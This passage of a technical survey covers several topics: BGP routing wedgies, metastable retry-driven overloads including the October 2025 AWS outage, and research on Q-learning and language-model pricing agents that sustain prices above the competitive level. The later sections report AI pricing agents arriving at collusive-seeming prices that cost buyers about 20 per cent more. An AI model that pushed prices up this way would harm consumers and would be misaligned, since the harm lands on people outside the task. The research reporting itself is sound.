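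No operator can see all of this from inside its own network. AS1's operator sees traffic arriving on the wrong link but doesn't know how AS3 ranks its neighbours. AS3 has two valid routes and picks the one from its customer, while AS2 has only one. Each operator could check its own configuration and find no mistake. Griffin and Huston conclude that an operator would need to know the policies of remote networks to understand the problem. They also warn that an attacker who briefly interrupts one connection could divert traffic for a long time.

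Some wedgies are harder to undo. If AS1 has two backup providers, it may have to disconnect from both at once. If it disconnects only from the one carrying traffic, the traffic moves to the other backup link. An operator might not think of disconnecting a link that appears idle.

In another of their examples, AS1 splits its addresses into two halves. Link A is the main link for the first half and the backup for the second, and link B is the reverse. A fault between two distant networks can leave some traffic for each half on its backup link. Resetting link B returns the first half to link A, but the second half stays stuck on A because B is its main link. Resetting link A returns the second half to link B but sends the first half back to its backup. To restore both halves, AS1 has to withdraw both backup routes, run without any backup for a while, and then announce them again. It can't calculate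 in advance how long that wait must be.

### A circle of preferences

AS2 and AS3 each prefer to send traffic to AS1 through the other. If both did so, the traffic would go back and forth between them and never reach AS1. One of them has to use its second choice, and whichever does so first leaves the other able to use its first choice. Routing researchers call this kind of circular preference a dispute wheel.

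Changing either ranking would leave only one stable state. If AS3 ranked AS4's route first, traffic would always return to the main link. If AS2 ignored the backup label, traffic would always use the backup link, which is not what AS1's operator wants. Both rankings are normal and work well with other neighbours, so the combination of policies sustains the wrong state.

*Formally Verified Convergence of Policy-Rich DBF Routing Protocols* (2021) attributes the extra stable states to the routing policies that BGP allows. These states could not arise if a route always became less attractive each time a network passed it on. In the example, AS2 ranks the backup route last, but AS3 ranks it first because it arrives from a customer. Nobody knows how to prevent this in BGP without also stopping networks from hiding commercially sensitive information from one another.

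Disagreement over a new policy can also create a wedgie. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013) considers what would happen if a Swedish provider and its Norwegian customer both adopted a secure version of BGP, but the Norwegian network put security above everything else while the Swedish one put its usual business preferences first. A link failure would move the pair from one stable state to another, and they would stay there after the link came back.

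### Finding the second state before a fault does

A common way to check a routing configuration is to simulate it until the routes stop changing. This finds one stable state but does not show whether others exist. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Multiple Converged States of Network Configurations*, proved that any network with several stable states contains a set of links that can switch it from one state to another if they are all disconnected and then reconnected.

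These links lead out of the dispute wheel. In the four-network example, traffic leaves the wheel through AS3's link to AS4 in the intended state, and through AS2's link to AS1 in the wrong one. While the exit link is down, the networks settle on routes that don't need it. When it comes back up, the router beside it already has a route that it ranks higher than the one through that link, so the networks don't return to their earlier routes.

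Yang and colleagues test for this by simulating the network, disconnecting and reconnecting each link in turn, and comparing the routes before and after. If the routes differ, the network has at least two stable states. Matching routes don't rule out a second stable state, because a wheel whose exit has several links may switch states only when all of them fail together. Yang and colleagues think that one link is usually enough, judging by the network layouts they examined. The number of simulations grows only linearly with the number of links.

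### A surge that leaves a server overloaded

John Nagle's *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (1984) describes a network in which computers sent several copies of each packet because replies were slow, and the copies kept the replies slow. Nagle called the condition stable and reported pushing a real network into it to check. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) groups this kind of problem with others under the name *metastable failure*, in which a temporary event overloads a system and the overload continues after the event is over.

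Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and its users make 80. If a user's program gets no answer within one second, it tries again, up to three attempts in all. The server works through its queue in order and can't detect which requests have timed out.

On a normal day every first attempt succeeds, so the load is 80 requests a second. Suppose a short surge leaves 1,000 requests in the queue. A new request then waits ten seconds and times out, as do its second and third attempts. The 80 requests a second become 240 attempts a second, and the queue grows by 140 a second because the server can handle only 100. Demand is back to normal and the server is working at full speed, but all its answers arrive too late.

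The overload lasts until demand falls below about 33. At a demand of 40, three attempts each make a load of 120, and the queue still grows. At 30 the load is 90, so the queue shrinks by 10 a second until answers begin to arrive in time. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the general formula for the demand below which a system is sure to recover:

$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C_{\text{norm}}}{w_L\,w_C}.$$

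Here $C_{\text{norm}}$ is the normal capacity, $w_L$ is the largest factor by which the overload can multiply the work, and $w_C$ is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the example, $w_L = 3$ and $w_C = 1$, which gives 33.

When demand is between 33 and 100, whether the server is overloaded depends on what demand was before. The server keeps up if demand rises slowly from a low level, until it reaches 100, but if demand falls from a high level, the server stays overloaded until demand drops below 33. Operators knowingly run their systems in this range because avoiding it would, in this example, mean paying for about two and a half times as much capacity.

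The retry rule does no harm if few programs use it. If a share $f$ of the requests come from programs that retry, the load can reach at most $80(1+2f)$, which exceeds 100 only when $f$ is above one eighth. Anyone who tested one such program against a healthy server would conclude that retrying makes it more reliable. (AI agents that keep resubmitting work to a shared job queue can flood it in the same way.)

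### How close the edge can be

Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect with MongoDB, a widely used database, running on three servers. Client programs made about 6,200 successful requests a second, waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then cut the main server's processing power for a few seconds and restored it.

The database recovered after a ten-second cut of 78 per cent, but after a ten-second cut of 80 per cent it did not recover within a 500-second run. Attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell to about 600. It did recover when the 80 per cent cut lasted only nine seconds, and when the cut lasted ten seconds but demand was about 30 per cent lower. These runs are perturbation tests that locate the edge of the basin of attraction, which testing only the 78 per cent cut would have missed.

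### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. They added one from Twitter, where some of them worked, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

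The 21 cases can't show what share of all outages are metastable, because companies mostly publish reports about severe incidents, and many reports leave out the details needed to recognise a loop. The researchers marked several of their own cases as only plausible. The AWS count is their closest figure to a rate, but it covers only the worst outages at one company.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

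AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage that began in northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and lasted until the following afternoon. A bug in AWS's software erased the internet address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m. Until then, the database trouble had lasted about as long as the fault that caused it.

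The next three hours fit the pattern of a metastable failure. AWS runs virtual machines on physical servers, and a program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each server. The program has to check each server every few minutes to keep its lease current, and AWS can't start new virtual machines on a server without a current lease. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases expired while the database was unreachable.

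When DynamoDB came back, the manager began to renew the expired leases. There were so many that the renewals timed out, which added retries to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The original fault was gone, but the manager made no headway, and the engineers had no established procedure for recovering it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again. Because the engineers took both steps together, it is unclear from the record whether either alone would have been enough.

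The rest of the outage fits this pattern less well. From 6:21 a.m. another system was slow to send network settings to new virtual machines, but it was working through a backlog, and AWS describes no loop that kept refilling it. Health checks failed on machines that were still waiting for their settings, so automatic safeguards took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched the safeguards off at 9:36 a.m., which stopped the connection errors while the cause was still present, an hour before the settings had caught up.

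### Predicting where a system will get stuck

Five months before the outage, engineers at AWS and academic colleagues published a way to look for such states in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rough mathematical model that takes seconds to run. It then checks the model's predictions in a simulation, on real cloud machines that imitate the work without doing it, and finally in a stress test of the actual service. Each step is slower and more realistic than the last, so the early steps narrow down what the later ones need to test.

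In one simulation, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. Demand jumps to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the server does not recover in the remaining half hour, because a full queue means a wait of about 15 seconds and the answers come too late. With the same retry rule but a queue that can hold only 35 requests, the server recovers. The wait is then at most about 3.5 seconds, so most requests that get into the queue are answered in time.

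The model also gives a basin border of about 40 requests in the queue and at least 30 waiting to retry. The queue tends to empty below this border and fill above it.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of model to predict how long recovery will take. In its example, the server again handles 10 requests a second. Demand is 9.5 requests a second, and each request times out after nine seconds and can be retried three times. After a surge, the queue stays full for at least ten minutes. Limiting demand to 8 requests a second empties it quickly, even though the formula from Huang and colleagues guarantees recovery only below 2.5. The formula's limit is lower because it assumes that every attempt times out. In this example, a full queue of about 100 requests means a wait of around ten seconds, just over the timeout,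 so some attempts probably still succeed.

Without retries, the same mathematics gives only one long-run outcome at a demand of 9.5, because a full queue always drains. Alvaro and colleagues proved that the queue also drains eventually with retries, because a run of quick answers will occur by chance. But the expected wait for it to drain rises steeply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests. This kind of overload is therefore an attractor only on the time scale that matters to users.

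In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as one of memory. They run two copies of a model on the same inputs, one starting empty and the other in a suspect state. If the outputs can keep differing forever, the system in effect retains a memory of an old shock. In one of their models, the server handles 3 requests a round. When more than 4 are waiting, clients send one duplicate for each request above 4, up to 3 duplicates a round, and these arrive in the next round.

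In this model, a burst of 9 requests leaves queues of 6, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 0 in the following rounds. A burst of 10 leaves a queue of 7, which never shrinks because the server handles 3 requests every round and 3 resent copies replace them, even if users make no new requests. Without the resending, a burst of 10 is gone after four rounds.

### Which loop to cut

When an overload continues after a surge has ended, something inside the system must be sustaining it, but the hysteresis alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Huang and colleagues found the same symptom in systems with quite different feedback loops.

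A network can fail to recover after losing the contents of its cache, a fast store of recent answers. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can support a website that receives 3,000 a second if the cache answers 90 per cent of them. If the cache is emptied, all 3,000 requests go to the database and time out. The website refills the cache only with answers that arrive in time, so the cache stays empty even if nobody retries.

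At Twitter, a long queue used up memory, so the software spent more time freeing memory and worked more slowly, which made the queue longer. During a load test, the success rate kept falling even after engineers cut the load to more than 20 per cent below a level the service had handled earlier that day. Shedding enough load eventually stopped the fall, but the rate stayed below Twitter's target until the engineers restarted the service.

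Restarting a system or turning users away can end any of these overloads, so recovery after either one doesn't identify the loop. A better test is to cut one suspected loop without changing demand, capacity or the existing queue. In the example with 80 requests a second, engineers would wait until the surge had passed, confirm that the server was still stuck, and then switch off retries. The load would drop from 240 requests a second to 80, and a queue of 1,000 would shrink by 20 a second. After 45 seconds, the queue would be short enough for answers to arrive in time. If the server stayed healthy when the engineers switched retries back on, they would know that retries had sustained the overload. If the server stayed stuck with retries off, they would have to look for another loop, such as an empty cache.

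The four MongoDB runs varied the shock and the demand but left retries on, so they support the retry explanation without proving it. The evidence for the cause of the wedgie is stronger because it comes from removing that cause. Restoring the main link changes nothing for AS2 and AS3, but cutting AS1's connection to AS2 breaks the two networks' dependence on each other and ends the wrong state.

There may also be more than one way to break a feedback loop. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and faces a demand of 30, with clients that retry every four steps. After a long enough surge, the number of unanswered requests grows without limit. The failure disappears if the clients wait longer after each attempt. It can also disappear if the clients keep retrying every four steps but the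 server handles new requests before retries. In this model, retries are therefore harmful only when the server spends its capacity on them.

Each component would recover if the other behaved well. The server clears its queue when fewer than 35 requests arrive per step, and the clients clear their list when answers arrive faster than new requests. After the surge, each one's attempt to recover keeps the other from recovering. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues prove that, in systems built from parts that can recover in this way, every metastable failure requires such a cycle. The symptom need not be overload. They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

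## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Agents that learn their policies by trial and error can end up in a stable state that nobody programmed, just as servers can stay overloaded under retry rules that engineers wrote. The best-studied case is a pair of programs that set prices for competing sellers and learn to keep prices well above the competitive level. Economists agree that this happens in simulations but disagree about what keeps the prices up. Each program may avoid undercutting the other because the other would retaliate, as in a cartel, or neither may have learned that undercutting is profitable. Both mechanisms can produce the same record of prices, so researchers have had to intervene in the market to tell them apart.

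### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Much of the debate uses a simulated market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers set their prices at the same moment, period after period. Each unit costs 1 to make. Buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing, according to a "logit" formula in which the cheaper product sells more but doesn't take the whole market. Seller 1's sales are

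$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}.$$

If each seller picks the best price given the other's, both charge 1.473, the competitive (Nash equilibrium) price, and each earn 0.223 a period. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.925 and earn 0.337 on each. But two separate sellers at 1.925 have a reason to undercut each other. If one drops to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925, the first earns 0.412 and the second earns 0.200.

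The sellers can choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states.

To measure how far prices have risen, researchers use a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. For an average price of 1.775, typical of these simulations, it is

$$\frac{1.775-1.473}{1.925-1.473} = 0.67.$$

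Calvano and colleagues apply the same scale to profits and get 0.85. The two figures are consistent because profits level off near the monopoly price. At a price of 1.775, each seller earns 0.322, about 86 per cent of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit.

### How the sellers learn

Each seller uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The seller keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 states and a column for each of the 15 prices. Each of the 3,375 entries, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total future profit from charging price $a$ in state $s$, with later profits counting for less.

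In each period, the seller finds the row for the last two prices and charges the price with the highest entry. Sometimes it charges a random price instead, to explore. It then observes its profit $\pi$ and the new state $s'$, and updates the one entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha = 0.15$ sets how much weight the algorithm gives new experience. The discount factor $\delta = 0.95$ is the value of a profit one period later relative to the same profit now.

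Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78 and one cuts its price to 1.62, for which its entry is 6.40. It earns 0.353, more than the usual 0.322. But the best entry in its new state is only 6.10, perhaps because low prices have tended to follow that state. The updated entry for the price cut is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.353 + 0.95 × 6.10) = 6.36, so the seller's estimate of the cut's value falls even though the cut raised its immediate profit.

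In the main experiment, sellers pick a random price in every period at first, but only about 2 per cent of the time after a million periods. This random exploration alone tests each entry about 20 times on average. Training ends when neither seller's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods. The programs start with no information about the market and can't communicate, but the profit index was still 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

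### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues follow a definition common among economists, under which collusion requires a scheme that rewards sellers for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting. High prices alone therefore weren't enough to show that the sellers were colluding. To test for such a scheme, they waited until a pair of sellers had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned policies again. This is called a perturbation test.

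The other seller responded by cutting its own price. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, that price dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The seller forced to cut lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the threat of a price war keeps prices high.

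They also considered whether the pair was simply returning to a resting point, as any stable system does. Their evidence against this came from small price cuts. When they forced one seller to cut its price by just 2 per cent, from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers charged about 1.55 in the next period. A system that moves straight back to its resting point wouldn't first move further away. But the entries in the sellers' tables for two neighbouring states can be completely different, so the pair can jump a long way before it returns.

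### The same response to a price rise

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt this market and trained 1,024 pairs for two million periods each. They then switched off learning and exploration, leaving each seller with a frozen policy, so that its responses came from what it had already learned.

The original result held up. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs (98 per cent) both sellers returned to their earlier pricing. About 60 per cent of the pairs had settled on constant prices, and the rest cycled through a set of prices.

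Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. This helps the rival, so a rule meant to deter undercutting should not trigger a price war in response. But in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and the pair then returned to its earlier prices, as before. Epivent and Lambin had already reported price wars after price rises in the same market.

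Two frozen tables always give the same next pair of prices from the same state. There are only 225 states, so the prices must eventually start repeating, whatever the starting state. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed every pair of tables from every state. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 states led to the same attractor, so these pairs would have returned to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar result, with 92 per cent of their sessions returning from every possible state, but they took it as a sign of how reliably the sellers restart cooperation.

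### Pairs that never learned anything

When prices return to their earlier level after a forced cut, that is good evidence of a learned scheme only if it rarely happens without one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked this with a null model, a comparison system without the supposed mechanism. They filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and ran the same test on them.

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
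|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that returned after a forced cut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns to an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

The random pairs had learned nothing but still returned in 70 per cent of trials, so most of the returns in the original test could have occurred without any punishment scheme. Training did have an effect, since the trained pairs had larger basins and returned almost three times as fast, usually to high prices.

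These results weaken the case for punishment but don't refute it. Suppose two sellers both follow a rule that charges 1.78 if both charged 1.78 last time or both charged 1.47, and charges 1.47 otherwise. Any departure, up or down, leads to one period at 1.47 and then a return to 1.78. The pair therefore has a single basin that covers every state, and it responds to price rises as well as cuts. The rule still punishes cuts, because a cut to 1.62 gains 0.031 in the first period and loses about 0.10 in the next. Repeating the cut after each return earns an average of 0.288 a period, compared with 0.322 for sticking to the rule. A system can therefore have both a global attractor and a working deterrent, and further tests are needed to separate them.

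Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first checked whether a table of this size can hold a punishment rule by writing two such rules by hand. One charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was too low, and raises its price again as soon as the rival does. The other, called a grim trigger, charges the competitive price forever after the rival's first low price. Both worked as intended against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods. The hand-written tables had clear bands of high and low prices, while the learned ones looked like random speckle almost everywhere.

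They then paired each trained seller with a grim trigger strategy that began by cooperating. Of the 2,048 sellers, 1,577 undercut it within four periods and so lost the high prices for good. This suggests that the sellers don't have a general habit of cooperating. It is weaker evidence about how they treat the partner they trained with, because a seller that has settled on prices with that partner may react to any other high price as a departure. Some of these undercuts may therefore have been the disputed response itself.

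### New partners

A seller that has learned a general strategy should be able to use it with a new partner. Researchers check this with a re-matching test, which pairs agents that trained separately. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested 2,000 random pairings of frozen sellers, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and prices fell below the competitive level in 7.4 per cent of the pairings.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price, the index was still only 0.14, so differences in those prices alone don't explain the low index for new partners. The sellers had learned the same price but different ways of returning to it from other prices.

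Once the sellers' policies are frozen, the high price depends on which policies are paired. It mostly disappeared when sellers were given new partners, even though the market and each seller's policy stayed the same. But training produced high prices in almost every pair, starting from random play, so the market and the learning rule together reliably generate pairs that keep prices high.

Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test in which the algorithms kept learning. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again as the new partners adapted. They settled in less than a tenth of the time the original training had taken, at a somewhat lower profit.

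Re-matching sellers with new partners doesn't show whether the original pairs punished undercutting. Two sellers with different punishment rules could easily trigger each other's punishments and never return to a high price. To test deterrence directly, researchers have to check whether a seller could have earned more by pricing differently against the partner it trained with.

### A plan that beats the partner

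The forced single-period price cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92 per cent). The average gain in the first period was 0.035, and the losses afterwards came to 0.208.

But a seller that cheats can plan for its rival's response, rather than cutting its price for one period and then returning to its old policy. Because the rival's table is frozen, the seller faces a planning problem with 225 states, which a computer can solve exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved it for all 2,048 sellers. The best plan raised discounted profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 sellers were already following a best plan, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

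Undercutting a partner that always charged 1.775 would raise profits by only about 10 per cent. Many of the best plans therefore probably also lead the partner to charge more than usual, by reaching states where its table has a high price for no good reason.

This is the strongest evidence in the audit because it measures deterrence directly. Under the rule with prices of 1.78 and 1.47, the best plan would gain nothing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation makes the simplest deviation unprofitable, but they argue that prices stay high because neither seller has tried the profitable ones.

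The result seems to conflict with the original paper. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions each seller was playing a best response at the prices it actually reached, and that sellers lost only 0.2 per cent of their profits on average by failing to optimise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as the gain from changing one price and then continuing with the old policy, which leaves out the gains from longer plans.

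Training may also explain part of the gap. Most of the audited pairs trained for a fixed time, and the simulation moved them to a random state every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without these resets, under the original stopping rule, and the best plan then gained 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to establish the typical gain, which might shrink further with more exploration. The audit also covers only one kind of demand and only sellers that store their policies in tables, whereas larger neural networks might learn real punishment.

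### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) addressed the alternative explanation in *Algorithmic collusion*, before the audit appeared. They call collusion genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, and spurious if the sellers are just missing a chance to earn more. They accept that both occur and ask which kinds of training lead to each.

The study compared two ways for sellers to explore prices. In the first, sellers try random prices, as in the 2020 experiments. In the second, called optimistic initialisation, every entry in the table starts out too high and the seller never picks a price at random. Each price it tries does worse than the table's estimate, so the seller lowers that entry and moves on to another price. Exploration stops once the estimates have fallen to realistic levels, even if the seller has tried some prices only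 when its rival was behaving unusually.

The test market had identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Calvano and colleagues first removed the sellers' memory, so that no seller could respond to its rival's last move, which made punishment impossible. Sellers that explored at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those with optimistic tables kept prices high. The results were similar when the researchers restored the memory but made the sellers care almost only about the current period. The randomly exploring sellers raised their prices only when they had memory and also valued the future enough, and they then earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits.

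These ablation tests support the punishment account for sellers that explore at random, because those sellers kept prices high only when punishment could work. But removing memory also makes exploring much easier, because a seller without memory has 15 entries to learn instead of 3,375 and can test each far more thoroughly. The discount-factor test avoids this problem because the table stays the same size, but Calvano and colleagues noted in 2020 that changing the discount factor also changes how fast new information replaces old.

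They also replied to the finding about price rises. A grim trigger responds to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase, so they consider a response to a price rise compatible with genuine collusion. They admit they find it puzzling that sellers would learn this strategy by trial and error.

Exploration also gets thinner when sellers have more prices to choose from and training time is fixed, because the same experience is spread over more entries. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices this way, the profit index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. So very thin exploration doesn't by itself push prices to their highest level. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.70 with 100 prices, but they let training continue until the policies were stable.

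### How a price locks in

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, work out mathematically when a price becomes permanent. Suppose exploration has ended and both sellers charge the high price $p^C$, which earns each of them $\pi^C$ a period. Charging it forever is worth $\pi^C/(1-\delta)$. They prove that the sellers stay there for good if two conditions hold. In the states that matter, $p^C$ must have the highest entry, and every other price $p$ must satisfy

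$$Q(p^C,p) \le \frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta},$$

where $Q(p^C,p)$ is the entry for charging $p$ after both sellers have charged $p^C$. With a profit of 0.322 and a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 6.44. If the entry for undercutting is 6 but undercutting is really worth 7, the seller never finds out, because it updates only the entries it uses.

Both conditions concern what the sellers have learned by the time exploration ends, and Chica and colleagues prove that learning can meet them. They start from a table of zeros and follow one unlikely path, on which both sellers draw the same high price every time they explore. The entries for undercutting then stay at zero, and the high price locks in without any punishment. With two sellers and 15 prices, their lower bound on the probability of this path can't exceed 1 in 50,625, so the proof shows that lock-in can happen but not how often. It also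 shows that the competitive price can lock in the same way.

By the 2023 definition, this kind of lock-in is spurious. The same theory also describes sellers that do punish. If their tables favour $p^C$ after both sellers have charged it, and the competitive price after anything else, the sellers are playing a grim trigger, which is a true equilibrium if they are patient enough. In the market with 15 prices, a grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price when the discount factor is above about 0.4. The simulated sellers' discount factor is 0.95, so they could have sustained that price through punishment, although the theorem doesn't show that they would learn to.

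A result that Chica and colleagues attribute to Bertrand and others (2025) comes closer. It concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a two-action game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two Q-learners sharing one table can provably learn to repeat their action after a good outcome and switch after a bad one. The rule with prices of 1.78 and 1.47 is a version of this strategy, so Q-learning can discover punishment at least in a simpler game. The proof relies on optimistic starting values, which Calvano and colleagues associate with spurious collusion.

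### Sellers that make the same mistakes

Other researchers have found high prices among sellers with no memory of past prices, which therefore can't punish a rival for undercutting. Banchio and Mantegazza studied such sellers in the prisoner's dilemma, with a high price as cooperation and a low price as defection. While both charge the low price, both earn little, and their estimates of what it earns fall. Once these drop below their estimates for the high price, they switch, and their profits rise. Eventually one seller explores and earns more by undercutting, and the other lowers its price too. Because both charge the low price often during the price war, their estimates for it soon fall again. The errors in the two sellers' estimates rise and fall together, and prices stay above the competitive level for much of the time.

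Keeping prices high depends on each seller updating only its estimate for the price it has just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that if each seller also works out what it would have earned at every other price, prices fall to the competitive level, at least for sellers that care only about current profits. More random exploration has a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

Errors can also match because the programs are identical. Hansen, Misra and Pai tested sellers that use the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which adds a bonus to the estimated profit of rarely tried prices and then picks the price with the highest total. The method makes no random choices, so two identical sellers tend to experiment with the same prices at the same time, and neither gets data on its profit when it alone charges less.

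Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested how far this extends by comparing several "bandit" algorithms, which learn from the profit at the price they charge and don't need a table of past states. Most converged to or near the competitive price. Identical UCB sellers kept prices high, but when UCB competed with a different algorithm, prices soon fell to the competitive level. The effect was also much weaker with more than three sellers. As in the re-matching test, high prices disappeared when the partner changed, but here it was enough for the sellers to use different algorithms.

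Firms can choose poor exploration deliberately, even though it makes their programs miss profits. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) models two firms that choose how much their memoryless Q-learners explore, knowing how the programs will perform in the long run. He proves that in every equilibrium of this choice both firms earn more than they would under competition. A firm can gain by exploring more than its rival, because its program then exploits the slower one. In his simulations, both firms therefore explore more than is best for them jointly, which lowers prices somewhat but not to the competitive level.

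High prices can also arise without a mistake. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a market in which one seller commits to a learning algorithm and a second seller then chooses how to price against it. The algorithm has a "no-regret" guarantee, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best single price would have done. They prove that both sellers earn at least a fixed share of monopoly revenue even if the second seller doesn't find the best response, as long as it does no worse than it would by pricing at random. This holds even if the second seller draws its prices from a probability distribution that doesn't depend on what the first seller does.

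A simple case shows why competition fails to drive the price down. Suppose that production is free, the monopoly price is 1 and the cheaper seller takes the whole market. The second seller's lottery gives a price above $p$ with probability $0.4/p$, for any $p$ from 0.4 up to 1. If the first seller charges any price $p$ in this range, it earns $p \times 0.4/p = 0.4$ on average. It earns less at any price below 0.4, so it has no reason to go that low, even though the competitive price is close to zero. The lottery can't contain a threat, because it stays the same whatever the first seller charges.

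### What buyers pay

At a price of 1.775, buyers pay about 20 per cent more than at the competitive price, whether or not either seller would punish the other for cutting its price. Abada, Harrington and colleagues, as quoted by Bichler and colleagues, write that "[h]arm to consumers comes from supra-competitive prices, not the policy functions" behind them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that the harm remains.

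The mechanism still matters for the law and for remedies. In the United States, collusion requires an agreement between firms, so programs that never communicate generally fall outside the definition, as Chica and colleagues point out. Some economists want regulators to look instead for punishment schemes. That approach would miss prices that stay high because no program tried to undercut, and regulators who test only by forcing a price cut could wrongly conclude that there is a scheme.

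There is less evidence from real markets. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, summarise a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent when both adopted pricing software. Margins didn't change at stations that adopted it but had no local competitor, which suggests that the interaction between sellers mattered. But price records don't reveal how the programs worked, and Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing software. Q-learning also needs hundreds of thousands of periods of training, which would take years even if sellers changed prices every few minutes. Firms could do much of that training in simulation, though, and language models that set prices don't start untrained.

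If high prices depend on a particular pair of policies, a regulator might try to break up the pair, for example by making firms retrain their software or by encouraging a new seller to enter. Pairing a seller with a new partner removes most of the price increase when policies are frozen, but sellers that kept learning in the 2020 experiment recovered much of it within tens of thousands of periods. When Calvano and colleagues had a third seller repeatedly enter and leave the market at random, the profit index dropped below 0.60 but stayed well above the competitive level.

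## Language models that set prices

Q-learning sellers must practice for hundreds of thousands of periods before they keep prices high. Language models are already trained, and two of them can reach high prices within a few hundred periods. Their owners steer them with written instructions. Researchers can change the wording of those instructions, the market, the other seller or the model's training, and test how the price responds.

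### What each seller sees

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put language models into the market from the Q-learning experiments, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. In some runs they multiplied all prices by 3.2 or 10, in case a model behaves differently with larger numbers, and then converted the results back to the original scale.

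Each seller sends its model a new prompt every period. The prompt contains the cost of a unit, a price above which nobody would buy, and a record of the seller's own sales and profits and both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods. It doesn't contain the demand formula or any hint that the rival is also a program. The model keeps no memory between periods, so the prompt also includes two short files that the model wrote in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights. The model writes out its reasoning, rewrites both files and sets a price.

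A GPT-4 seller with no competitors found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with both files intact, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers emptied them after every period.

According to the prompt, the model's "top priority" is to maximise the user's profit in the long run. The prompt does not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

### Two endings to one prompt

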